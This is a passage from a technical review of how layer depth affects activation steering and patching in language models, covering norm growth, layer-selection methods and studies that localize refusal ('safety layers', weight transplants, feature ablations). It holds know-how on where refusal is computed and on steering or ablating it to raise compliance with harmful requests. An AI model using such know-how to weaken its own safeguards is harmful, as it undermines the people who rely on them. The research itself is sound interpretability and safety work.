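*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, measured average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. At that rate the norm doubles every 16 layers and grows about eightfold over all 48 layers. Its preferred explanation is that layers normalize their input, which makes it hard to cancel an old feature but easy to drown it out by writing new ones slightly larger. Csordás and colleagues add that some growth follows from the architecture. In an untrained model, normalization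 gives every layer's output the same expected size, so each output is a smaller share of a growing total. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this.

This growth is enough to move a peak. If the norm in the 32-layer toy network grows by 4.5% per layer and a vector's effect is proportional to its size relative to that norm, the best layer for a fixed-length vector moves from layer 16 to layer 11. But gradual growth can't explain every feature of a real curve. It would make each layer's relative contribution decline steadily, whereas Csordás and colleagues found that the contribution stayed level for a stretch and then dropped sharply.

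The usual correction is to report the strength of a steering vector v relative to the typical state at that layer:

η(l) = |α| · ‖v‖ / average ‖h(l)‖

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a ratio of this kind because the same raw coefficient α means different things at different layers and in different models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each vector by the norm of the state at the token where it is added, and warns that one fixed strength would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that a vector computed as a difference of averages also needs normalizing, because its length otherwise varies unpredictably.

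Matching relative strength doesn't remove every effect of depth. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering stopped working properly at layer 24 of a two-billion-parameter model, a relative depth of 0.92. The experiment multiplied its steering coefficients by each layer's norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The vectors at layer 24 were therefore about 2.5 times as long, and the paper attributes the incoherent output to this added strength. But if the vectors grew only in proportion to the norm, their relative size was unchanged, and steering of the same relative size disrupted the last layers more than the layers just below them. In a nine-billion-parameter model, most features at a relative depth of 0.86 needed larger coefficients than any the researchers had tried, so the apparent limit on steering depth is partly a result of the range they tested.

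Normalization can also produce a dip at particular layers, which could be mistaken for a gap between two stages. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve a Qwen model's mathematical reasoning, and vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. To find the cause, the researchers trained vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered once they inserted the vector after the normalization at the start of layer 25, so passing through the normalization had weakened it.

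Norm growth affects measurements as well as interventions. If two states stay ten degrees apart while their norms grow from 10 to 100, the distance between them grows from 1.7 to 17. A curve of raw distances will then rise with depth even though the directions are no further apart. Measuring angles instead avoids this problem. *Angular Steering* (2025), which found exponential norm growth in every model it tested, also reports that harmful and harmless prompts diverge progressively over the layers.

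### Distance from the output

A vector added at layer l affects the output both directly and through the responses of later layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final state as

h(L) = h(l) + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of what layers l to L − 1 write after the intervention. Because each of those layers normalizes its input, its response stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. R has 24 terms if one steers at layer 8 of a 32-layer model, but only two at layer 30. A late vector must do nearly all its work directly, by changing the scores that the output matrix gives to individual tokens. That may be enough to favour a particular word. It is less likely to be enough for a behaviour that needs further computation, so the steering curve for such a behaviour will tend to fall near the output.

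Patching a whole state has the opposite tendency, because a deeper patch brings in the results of more layers and leaves fewer to undo them. For example, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) studies why two prompts with the same meaning can lead a model to different answers, using 12 ways of presenting multiple-choice questions. At a chosen layer, Liu and Chu overwrote the state for one prompt with the state for the other, then let the model continue. They call this steering, but it is a form of patching. They measured the remaining difference between the two runs' log probabilities for the correct answer.

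| Layer of the overwrite (Qwen1.5-4B) | Remaining difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | – |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 71% |

Deeper overwrites also worked better in all 11 models and on all four sets of questions that Liu and Chu tried. This supports their claim that differences between hidden states cause prompt sensitivity, but it doesn't show that prompt sensitivity arises late in the network. Overwriting every token's state would have made the two runs essentially identical from that layer on, so the remaining difference presumably comes from tokens that weren't overwritten. Attention can bring in information from those tokens at every later layer, and a deeper overwrite leaves fewer later layers. The measured difference would therefore shrink with depth even if all layers contributed equally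 to prompt sensitivity.

### Coarse grids and thresholds

Liu and Chu measured only three depths, so their results cannot show whether the last 0.73 disappears evenly over the final quarter of the network or mostly at one layer. A coarse grid can also change the apparent shape of a curve. In the toy model, measuring layers 8, 16 and 24 gives a peak at 16, but measuring layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 gives 0.11, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.11, which looks like a plateau in the middle of the network.

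A threshold turns a smooth curve into a band with edges. If the band includes every layer where the toy effect is at least 90% of its maximum, it runs from layer 11 to layer 21. With a 50% cut-off it runs from layer 5 to layer 27, and neither pair of edges corresponds to anything in the network.

A threshold inside the model can have a similar effect on behaviour. Suppose patching restores another 1/32 of a refusal signal with each deeper layer, and the model refuses once it has half the signal. Refusal then jumps from never to always at layer 16, even though the signal grows evenly. If prompts differ slightly in how much signal they need, the jump spreads over a few layers. The steep recovery that Lee and colleagues saw when they patched a damaged Llama model could reflect either a few decisive layers or a gradual build-up that crosses such a threshold. Replacing the refusal rate with a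 continuous measure, such as the log probability of the first words of a refusal, would help distinguish the two.

### Evidence that would identify a real stage

A steering scan usually changes two things at once, the layer that supplies the vector and the layer that receives it. Varying them separately would test the explanation behind the toy model. If the vector always comes from layer 24, the toy effect is 0.75 × (1 − l/L), which falls steadily with the layer of injection and has no peak. If a real stage at layers 14 to 17 has to act on the vector, the effect should stay high for injections below layer 14 and drop for injections above layer 17. Because of representational drift, a direction taken from layer 24 may mean something different at layer 8, so a failure at an early layer would be ambiguous unless the researcher first translated the vector between the two layers.

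Patching only what a single layer adds, instead of the whole state, would show whether a few layers supply most of the signal. In the toy network, each layer supplies about 3% of it. This test can miss a stage if other layers compensate for the patched one, so it should be repeated with groups of neighbouring layers and with groups of the same size elsewhere. Swapping layers could also help. If a boundary between stages is real, swapping the two layers on either side of it should damage the behaviour more than swapping two neighbouring layers within a stage.

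Another control is to compare the refusal curve with curves for unrelated behaviours. If steering towards a formal tone or towards answering in French peaks at the same layer as steering towards refusal, the peak probably reflects general properties of the network, such as norm growth and the number of layers left. These properties would not as easily explain a peak that appears only for refusal.

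It may also become possible to remove norm growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture that separates the direction of the residual stream from its length, so that a layer's computation doesn't depend on the norm. If late layers still had little influence in such a network, norm growth could not be the reason. The result would only partly carry over to ordinary transformers, because a model trained without norm growth might distribute computation across its layers differently.

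## Choosing the layer for a steering vector

Engineers can choose a layer for steering without knowing why it works better than others, but the layer and strength they choose must also work on inputs they haven't tried. They usually build a vector at every layer from contrasting examples, then compare layers and strengths on validation data. They then fix one combination, test it on new data, and separately check that the model hasn't lost general ability.

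This practice comes from contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a paper on Llama 2. The method presents each question twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that shows its opposite. It records the state at the answer in both cases and averages the differences:

v(l) = average of [h⁺(l) − h⁻(l)]

For refusal, h⁺ comes from an answer that declines the request and h⁻ from one that complies. Adding αv(l) to the residual stream should push the model towards refusal if α is positive and away from it if α is negative.

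### Scanning every layer, then a window of nine

*How Far Can You Steer?* gives an explicit rule for choosing the layer and applies it to seven behaviours in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each behaviour has separate sets of examples for computing the vector, for validation and for the final test. For refusal, there are 275 examples for computing the vector, 92 for validation and 91 for the final test.

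The rule uses a score B(α, l), the average probability that the model gives to the behaviour-matching answer, out of two, while someone steers it at layer l with strength α. A coarse scan computes B(+1, l) − B(−1, l) at every layer and takes the layer with the largest difference as an anchor. A finer scan then covers the nine layers centred on the anchor, with strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and records the best gain in each direction:

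G⁺(l) = largest value of B(α, l) − B(0, l) for α > 0

G⁻(l) = largest value of B(0, l) − B(α, l) for α < 0

The chosen layer is the one that maximizes G⁺(l) + G⁻(l) within the window. In a 32-layer model, the two scans require testing 118 different combinations of layer and steering strength, compared with 256 for trying every strength at every layer.

This saving means that a layer outside the window can't be chosen, even if it would have been the best at strength 2. Adding the two gains can also favour the wrong layer for someone who needs only one of them. Suppose one layer can raise refusal by 0.20 and lower it by 0.05, while another can raise it by 0.10 and lower it by 0.30. The rule favours the second layer, although a defender who wants more refusals would gain twice as much from the first.

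The study checks general ability only after it has chosen the layer. At each steering strength, it measures accuracy on MMLU (knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). For a given limit of −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, it allows a strength if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is no worse than that limit on every benchmark. It then fixes the final setting at the allowed strength with the largest behavioural gain. Because the layer choice ignores ability, another layer might have given a similar gain with less damage.

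On the final test, steering shifted the behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect. But the check on general ability covered only what the three benchmarks measure. Even with the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by an average of 10 points, though in most individual cases the test was too small to confirm a decline.

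### Predicting the layer without steering

A scan is slow if every setting requires the model to write answers and a second model to judge them. Some researchers therefore try to predict the useful layers from the contrasting examples alone.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure how well the examples agree on a direction. They combine five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors at each layer. They take each difference at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer, and compute

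A(l) = average of cos(vᵢ(l), vⱼ(l)) over all pairs of examples i and j

A value of 1 means every example points the same way, and a value near 0 means they share no direction. The researchers call this measure prompt-boundary alignment and use it only to find layers. They average over the answer tokens to get the steering vector, because vectors made this way steered better.

Layers with high alignment were more likely to allow strong steering. Robertson and colleagues tested whether this could shorten the search for a good layer and strength. They gave an optimizer 50 trials for each of 20 concepts in three models. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for coherence, and the optimizer maximized the mean of the two scores. Searching only the 15 best-aligned layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score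 from 13.7 to 8.2, and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. The restriction did noticeable harm in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, with a worst loss of 10.8 points. These failures mostly occurred where alignment at the end of the prompt did not follow alignment in the answers, which an engineer can check before steering. The comparison was with a search over all layers, and any sensible restriction to 15 layers would save some trials, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from alignment.

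Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, score layers by how widely the examples spread. They standardize the activations at each layer, compute the difference vector for each pair of examples, and treat these vectors as a cloud of points. The score is the total length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points:

s(l) = sum of the link lengths in the minimum spanning tree

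The method is topological because these lengths are also the distances at which separate clusters merge as one gradually joins nearby points. Moving the whole cloud doesn't change the score, so the average difference, which is the steering vector, affects the score only through the standardization.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly compare their method with an earlier one, LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by adding two terms. One measures how well the two classes separate along the steering vector, and the other measures how closely the individual differences align with it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the examples become more variable while the class averages stay fixed, the separation term falls and their own score rises. The two criteria can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show that the layer with more spread is better for steering. There is some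 reason to expect it to be worse, since a single average represents a varied set of differences less well.

The evidence for the score is therefore empirical. Nguyen and colleagues tested six persona traits, such as conscientiousness, in five models. They built each vector from about 700 example pairs and used 100 held-out examples for evaluation. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the trait-matching answer when each method chose a single layer.

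| Model | Unsteered | Random layer, middle third | Separation only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
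| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

TopoSteer beat a random layer from the middle third of the network by 1.4 points on average and LayerNavigator by 0.4. Choosing the layer by separation, the measure closest to a probe's accuracy, did no better than choosing at random, so the layer where a behaviour is easiest to detect was a poor guide to where steering could change it.

The last column uses a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. Nearly all of its advantage over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen-3B, where it chose the final layer for all six traits. Always steering that model at its final layer would have given the same result. The variant also tends to favour layers where the direction varies across examples, which is roughly the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues look for. The two teams used different traits, models and token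 positions, so both could be right about their own data, but neither predictor has yet been shown to work in general.

Predicting which layers to steer also worked less well than testing them. Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which steers at candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns to choose layers for each input. Averaged over budgets of one to three layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%. The complete evaluation took only 7.5 minutes longer with W2S-Multi (15.9 against 8.4), so an engineer with labelled validation prompts has little reason not to test the layers.

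### How far the best layer moves

The rule in *How Far Can You Steer?* chose layer 13 for refusal in all three of the 32-layer models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The study gives their relative depths as 0.42 and 0.67, counting the last layer as 1. Applying the relative depth from a Llama model to Qwen would mean steering at layer 11 or 12, six or seven layers below layer 18.

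Within each model, the layers selected for the seven behaviours were at most four apart, and refusal always shared its layer with at least three other behaviours, including hallucination. As discussed in the previous section, a shared peak suggests a general property of the network more than a stage specific to refusal. The side effects of steering one behaviour on the others also support this reading, since they were largest at a relative depth of about 0.4, with steering strength matched to the size of the residual stream.

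The best layer varies more for other kinds of behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the layers that Stolfo and colleagues found best for 26 instructions about format and language. In Phi-3-mini, which has 32 layers, layer 15 was best for 15 of the instructions. But the best layers for three instructions about letter case were far apart: layer 6 for how often to use words in capitals, layer 18 for writing everything in lower case and layer 26 for writing everything in capitals. Robertson and colleagues also found that their 20 concepts, which range from sycophancy to constant mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, peaked at different depths. They argue that using one layer for all concepts can make steering look unreliable when the problem is the choice of layer.

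Small errors can matter too. For three traits in Nguyen and colleagues' results for Qwen-3B, which has 36 layers, different methods chose layers 22 and 23.

| Trait | Unsteered | Steered at layer 22 | Steered at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 62.6 | 59.2–59.4 | 65.1 |
| Alliance building | 75.4 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| Impact maximization | 60.5 | 55.9–56.3 | 62.0 |

In all three cases, steering at layer 22 made the trait less likely than it was without steering, but steering at layer 23 made it more likely. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain this reversal, because results differed by less than half a point when two methods chose the same layer. Steering at layer 23 also raised perplexity by between a quarter and a half, which suggests less fluent text. For conscientiousness, the score was 69.4 without steering, 69.7 with steering at layer 12, about 61 at layer 21,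 73.6 at layer 23 and 77.9 at the final layer. A nine-layer window around layer 23 would have missed the final layer.

These comparisons all used strength 1, and the best layer can change with strength, partly because the residual stream's norm grows with depth. Robertson and colleagues found that layer and strength interact strongly. For some concepts, a broad range of settings worked well, while for others a small change in layer or strength removed much of the effect.

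They attribute some of this difference to how much the direction changes from one question to the next. For each concept, they divided the average similarity between difference vectors from the same question by the average similarity between all the difference vectors. A high ratio means that the direction is stable within a question but varies between questions, so a single average vector is a compromise. Concepts with higher ratios tended to need more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and to reach lower best scores (−0.46). A precise layer from one study is less trustworthy for concepts with high ratios.

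### Where a prompt does its steering

A system prompt such as "agree with the user" also changes a model's activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured those changes layer by layer. They generated answers with the steering prompt in place, then ran the same answers through the model without it. The difference between the two states at layer l is the prompt's accumulated effect up to that layer. To isolate what one layer adds, they gave layer l the steered state from the layer below, but replaced the states of the steering prompt's own tokens with unsteered ones so the layer could no longer use the instruction. The layer's local contribution was the part of its output that this replacement removed.

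They compared these profiles with the layers that Chen and colleagues selected in 2025 for steering towards three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the selected layer was either the last one with a high local contribution or the layer immediately after it. The accumulated effect also began to level off at about that depth.

The toy model in the previous section may explain this. If the layers stop adding to a signal at layer 15, a vector taken there already carries the whole signal. Using a later layer gains no more of the signal and leaves fewer layers to respond to it.

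The match in 8 of 9 cases is weaker evidence than it appears. Chen and colleagues hadn't tested Llama-3.2-3B, so Heyman and Vandeputte chose the layer themselves for the three cases from that model. The other six cases come from only two models, and they aren't independent, because the profile within a model was nearly the same for all three traits. Allowing either of two layers also makes a match easier, as does judging by eye which contributions count as high. The profile is still useful for deciding where to begin a scan, since it takes little compute. Predicting the layer for new models before running the scan would be a real test of it.

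### Choosing and reporting on the same data

A scan selects the layer with the highest measured effect, and part of that effect may be luck. Suppose all 32 layers of a model work equally well, and an engineer tests each one on a different set of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each result has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 32 will look about 10 points better than it is. Trying several strengths at each layer adds more chances for a lucky result. Using the same questions for every layer reduces the bias, because an easy set helps all layers equally, but doesn't eliminate it.

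The remedy is to report the result on data that was not used to make the choice. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the validation examples and 0.124 on the final test, so the selection caused hardly any bias, probably because the real effects were large compared with the noise. The limits on ability were much less reliable. Under the 1-point limit, 24 of the selected settings used some steering. On new data, 23 of them still changed the behaviour, but only 9 still met the limit on all three benchmarks. Choosing the strongest setting that passes a test favours settings that passed by luck. The confidence intervals are also wide compared with a 1-point limit, so some of the 15 failures may not reflect real damage.

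Robertson and colleagues used separate questions to build the vectors and to evaluate them, but their optimizer used the scores on the evaluation questions. Each best score is therefore the highest of up to 50 results on the same questions, and is probably somewhat too high. This matters less for their main comparison, because both searches used the evaluation scores and had the same number of trials.

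Choosing between methods after seeing the results creates a similar bias. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons across five models and three layer budgets. Their table shows that this count is for the variant that uses only directions, while the standard score won 7, lost 7 and tied one. In an appendix, they searched many other topological scores, seven distance measures and four layer budgets, and took the best combination for each model and trait. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases and scored 4.0 points higher on average. Nguyen and colleagues call this an after-the-fact upper bound. No single score was best throughout, so an engineer with a new model would not know which score to use.

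Testing a setting on fresh examples from the same dataset doesn't show whether it works on a different kind of task. *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors from questions about one subject and tested them on another. Vectors that had worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect. The study also took refusal settings chosen on two-way questions and tested them on free-form answers. Steering towards refusal had raised the probability of a refusing answer on the two-way questions, but it didn't raise the average refusal rating of the free-form answers. On a judge model's scale from 0 to 4, that average was 2.62 without steering, 2.51 with steering towards refusal and 2.25 with steering away from it.

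## Finding the safety layers of an aligned model

A layer can be good for steering even if it isn't where a model normally computes whether to refuse. Li and colleagues argue for the stronger claim that in each of four aligned chat models, a short run of consecutive layers, which they call safety layers, detects harmful requests. They also argue that the very first layers play no part in this. They look for the exact first and last safety layers because they propose to freeze the whole run during fine-tuning.

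### From an angle gap to a first band

The search starts from the similarity gap, the extra angle between a harmful and a harmless prompt. The gap is close to zero in the first few layers, then widens quickly and levels off. The initial band runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off. Both endpoints stayed about the same when Li and colleagues replaced their shared prompt template with each model's own chat template.

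Li and colleagues conclude that alignment creates the safety layers, because the gap was absent from the pretrained versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma. The fourth model, Phi-3, has no public pretrained version. But the aligned models had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of chat training. Later work with probes also found that base models do distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

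Li and colleagues regard the gap as only a rough guide, partly because an angle discards much of the information in the two vectors. To locate the band's edges more precisely, they scale the weights of a band of layers by a factor α and see how the model's refusals change. They first tested harmful requests. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of requests the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so they couldn't tell from the count whether layer 6 belonged in the band.

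They therefore switched to over-refusal, using 721 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding verbs. They reason that over-refusal is a side effect of alignment, so strengthening the safety layers should increase it. The test is cheap because these models begin a refusal with a stock phrase, and four to eight generated tokens are enough to recognize it. If R(i, j) is the number of prompts refused with layers i to j scaled up, the search has two steps:

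j* = the upper bound j that maximizes R(i, j), with i from the initial band

i* = the lower bound i that maximizes R(i, j*)

With α below 1, the same search looks for the fewest refusals.

### The search in Llama-2-7b-chat

Without scaling, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of the 721 harmless prompts. Li and colleagues set α to 1.15, kept the lower bound at layer 9, and varied the upper bound.

| Scaled layers | 9–12 | 9–13 | 9–14 | 9–15 | 9–16 |
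|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 187 | 227 | 237 | 218 | 219 |

The count peaks at layer 14. They then kept that upper bound and moved the lower one.

| Scaled layers | 8–14 | 7–14 | 6–14 | 5–14 | 4–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 263 | 268 | 297 | 189 | 202 |

This gives a band from layer 6 to layer 14. But the search chose the upper bound while the lower bound was 9 and didn't retest it after the lower bound moved to 6, so layers 6 to 13 or 6 to 15 might have produced more than 297 refusals. Testing every combination of the bounds in the two tables would take 30 tests instead of 10, which is feasible when each answer needs only a few tokens. The search also can't find a band with a gap in it, or a second band elsewhere. The count rises again from 189 to 202 when layer 4 is added, but the table ends there. The choice of layer 14 over layer 13 depends on ten prompts out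 of 721, so a different set of prompts could reverse it.

The sudden drop at layer 5 is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution, in which scaling an unrelated layer reduces the safety layers' share of the total. Yet adding layer 5 to the nine layers already scaled removed 108 of the 128 extra refusals, even though the scaling of those nine did not change. Scaling layer 5 may instead disrupt every layer above it by changing their input. In that case, the lower edge would mark where scaling starts to do damage, and layer 5 might still contribute to refusal.

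The result also depends on α. Li and colleagues raise it in steps of 0.05 until the refusal counts for neighbouring bands have a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. At 1.05, the four bands they tested in Llama-2-7b-chat gave between 183 and 187 refusals, and layers 9 to 16 had the highest count, not layers 9 to 14. At 1.5, a scaled Llama-3 answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense. Choosing α for a large spread makes a clear peak more likely, but doesn't guarantee that the peak is in the right place. The best evidence that the peak can be in the right place comes from Phi-3, where layers 11 to 15 were selected both by scaling by 1.2, which raised refusals from 270 to 368, and by scaling by 0.8, which lowered them to 149.

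The final bands are layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini and 6 to 11 in Gemma-2b. Li and colleagues place them in the middle of the network, but in the two Llama models they start at a relative depth of 0.19 and end before the midpoint. In Gemma-2b, which has 18 layers, the band runs from 0.33 to 0.61.

The search maximizes refusals of harmless prompts with alarming verbs, so it may find the layers that make a model sensitive to those verbs. Scaling could also make the model more inclined to refuse anything. Counting how often it refuses ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, would test this.

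### A three-stage interpretation

Li and colleagues propose that an aligned model processes a request in three stages. The early layers form a preliminary picture of the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the later layers analyze the meaning. Their evidence includes attention maps for short questions in Llama-2 and Phi-3, where the early layers attend mostly to words such as "how" and "the", and the later layers attend to the key phrases.

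They also copied weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its pretrained version and had GPT-4o rate the quality of answers to 100 harmful questions. Copying the second half of the layers raised the average rating from 1.88 to 3.19, and the model still showed no tendency to refuse. Copying the first half, which includes the safety layers, raised it to 2.03. This fits their view that later layers matter more for fluent, logical answers. But for the first half they report only answer quality, not how often the model refused, which would have been the most direct test of the safety layers.

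The order of the stages is also puzzling. This account puts the detection of malicious intent before the understanding of meaning, but telling a request to kill a process from a request to kill a person seems to require some of that understanding. The attention maps can't resolve this, because they show which tokens a layer reads from, not what it computes with them.

### Moving refusal into an unaligned model

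Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran a more direct test on two pairs of models. In each pair, they transplanted selected weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one and counted the refusals that resulted. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the 28-layer reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second was a safety-tuned Llama and the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers.

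Each test set contains up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses and the unaligned one answers, so copying every weight should restore nearly all the refusals. The table shows how many refusals were restored, out of 30, on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Weights copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
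| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Five middle layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MLPs of layers 8–11 | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

Copying MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights in all six comparisons. On 100 new prompts for the RealSafe pair, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the MLPs. However, MLP weights outnumber attention weights by roughly four to one in Llama-3.1-8B and seven to one in the Qwen-based model, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. Copying only about as many MLP weights as attention weights would show whether MLP weights restore more refusals per weight. Some refusals also need both kinds of weight. On SGXSTest, the Llama pair's MLP weights restored 4 of 30 refusals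 and its attention weights restored none, although the complete aligned model refuses these prompts.

Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers to locate refusal by depth. A greedy search added one block at a time, choosing whichever helped most in combination with those already added. They ran the search on two model pairs with three test sets each, and in all six cases it chose layers 8 to 11 first. These layers lie within Li and colleagues' bands for both Llama models.

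Layers 8 to 11 consistently ranked first, but often by small margins. In four searches, they beat the next-best block by a single refusal. In the RealSafe pair's SGXSTest search, five of the seven blocks tied at 3. In the Llama pair's SGXSTest search, every block restored 0, so the order depended on the tie-break, which counted harmless answers that weren't explicit refusals. The models also sampled their answers at random, so a repeat could change a margin of one. On the 100 new prompts, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11. The consistent ranking suggests that the effect is modestly concentrated in layers 8 to 11, with much of it elsewhere.

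Copying five consecutive middle layers restored nothing in the Llama pair, even though the copy included their attention weights. Zong and colleagues don't specify which five layers they copied. If the layers were centred in a 32-layer model, they would be roughly layers 14 to 18 and would not include layers 8 to 11. This failure therefore doesn't contradict the search result, but it is evidence against the general idea that refusal is stored in the middle of the network.

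A block's effect also depends on which other blocks are copied. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while copying them together restored 21. The MLPs of layers 20 to 23 restored none when copied alone, but adding them last raised the count from 12 to 21, so testing blocks only in isolation would have missed their contribution.

Other additions reduced refusal in five of the six searches. In the RealSafe pair, six blocks restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, but adding the seventh, layers 0 to 3, lowered this to 19 and raised over-refusals from 9 to 11 out of 30. The full set of aligned MLPs therefore did worse on both measures than the set without layers 0 to 3. One possible reason is the mismatch between a copied layer and the inputs it receives from its new neighbours. This problem may be worse in the Llama pair, because its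 aligned model came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama and so differs from the pretrained host in much more than safety.

### Recognizing harm and writing the refusal

Some studies place the important components much later. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2-7b-chat, the same model in which Li and colleagues identified layers 6 to 14 as the safety layers. Probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 99% accuracy starting around layer 10. But the attention heads and MLPs that contributed most to the choice between refusing and answering appeared only from around layer 20. One of them, a head in layer 21, promotes apologetic words.

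He and colleagues found these components with direct logit attribution, which multiplies each component's output c by the output matrix and compares the scores of two tokens:

refusal score = c · u("Sorry") − c · u("Sure")

Here u is the column of the output matrix for that token. The score counts only what a component contributes directly to the next token. Suppose layer 8 produces a signal that causes a head in layer 21 to promote "Sorry". Direct attribution would assign the whole effect to layer 21, even though scaling layer 8 would also change how often the model refuses. Both locations can therefore be correct for Llama-2-7b-chat.

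*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar division in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9, while the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal grew in length from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Growth in the residual stream's norm may account for part of that increase, but it wouldn't explain why the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in magnitude. A method that looks for the clearest harm signal will therefore choose a different layer in this model from one that looks for the largest change towards refusal.

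The depth can also depend on what the model is refusing. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a layer's state into features, to find 250 features associated with harmful requests and 250 associated with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They removed each set at layers 9, 20 and 31, and a judge model rated compliance from 0 to 5.

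| Features removed | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, tested on harmful requests | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Self-reference, tested on questions about the model | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Removing the harmful-content features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20. At layer 31, it also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 and changed the answers to harmful requests from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Khindkar and Povarova take this as a sign that layer 31 deals with the language of refusal more than the category of request.

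They also interpret the different profiles as evidence of two separate mechanisms. The evidence for an earlier effect on self-reference is weak, because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. At layer 20, the confidence interval for the self-reference effect runs from −0.15 to 0.55. With only three layers tested, the harmful-content effect could begin anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20.

### The token position

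Li and colleagues measure the gap at the final template token. Information about harm can reach that token only through attention, so the layer where the gap opens shows when the information arrives. The model may have detected the harm several layers earlier, at the tokens of the request.

The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that normally follow the user's instruction, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A layer curve measured at the final template token may therefore reflect a step in refusal that depends partly on the template.

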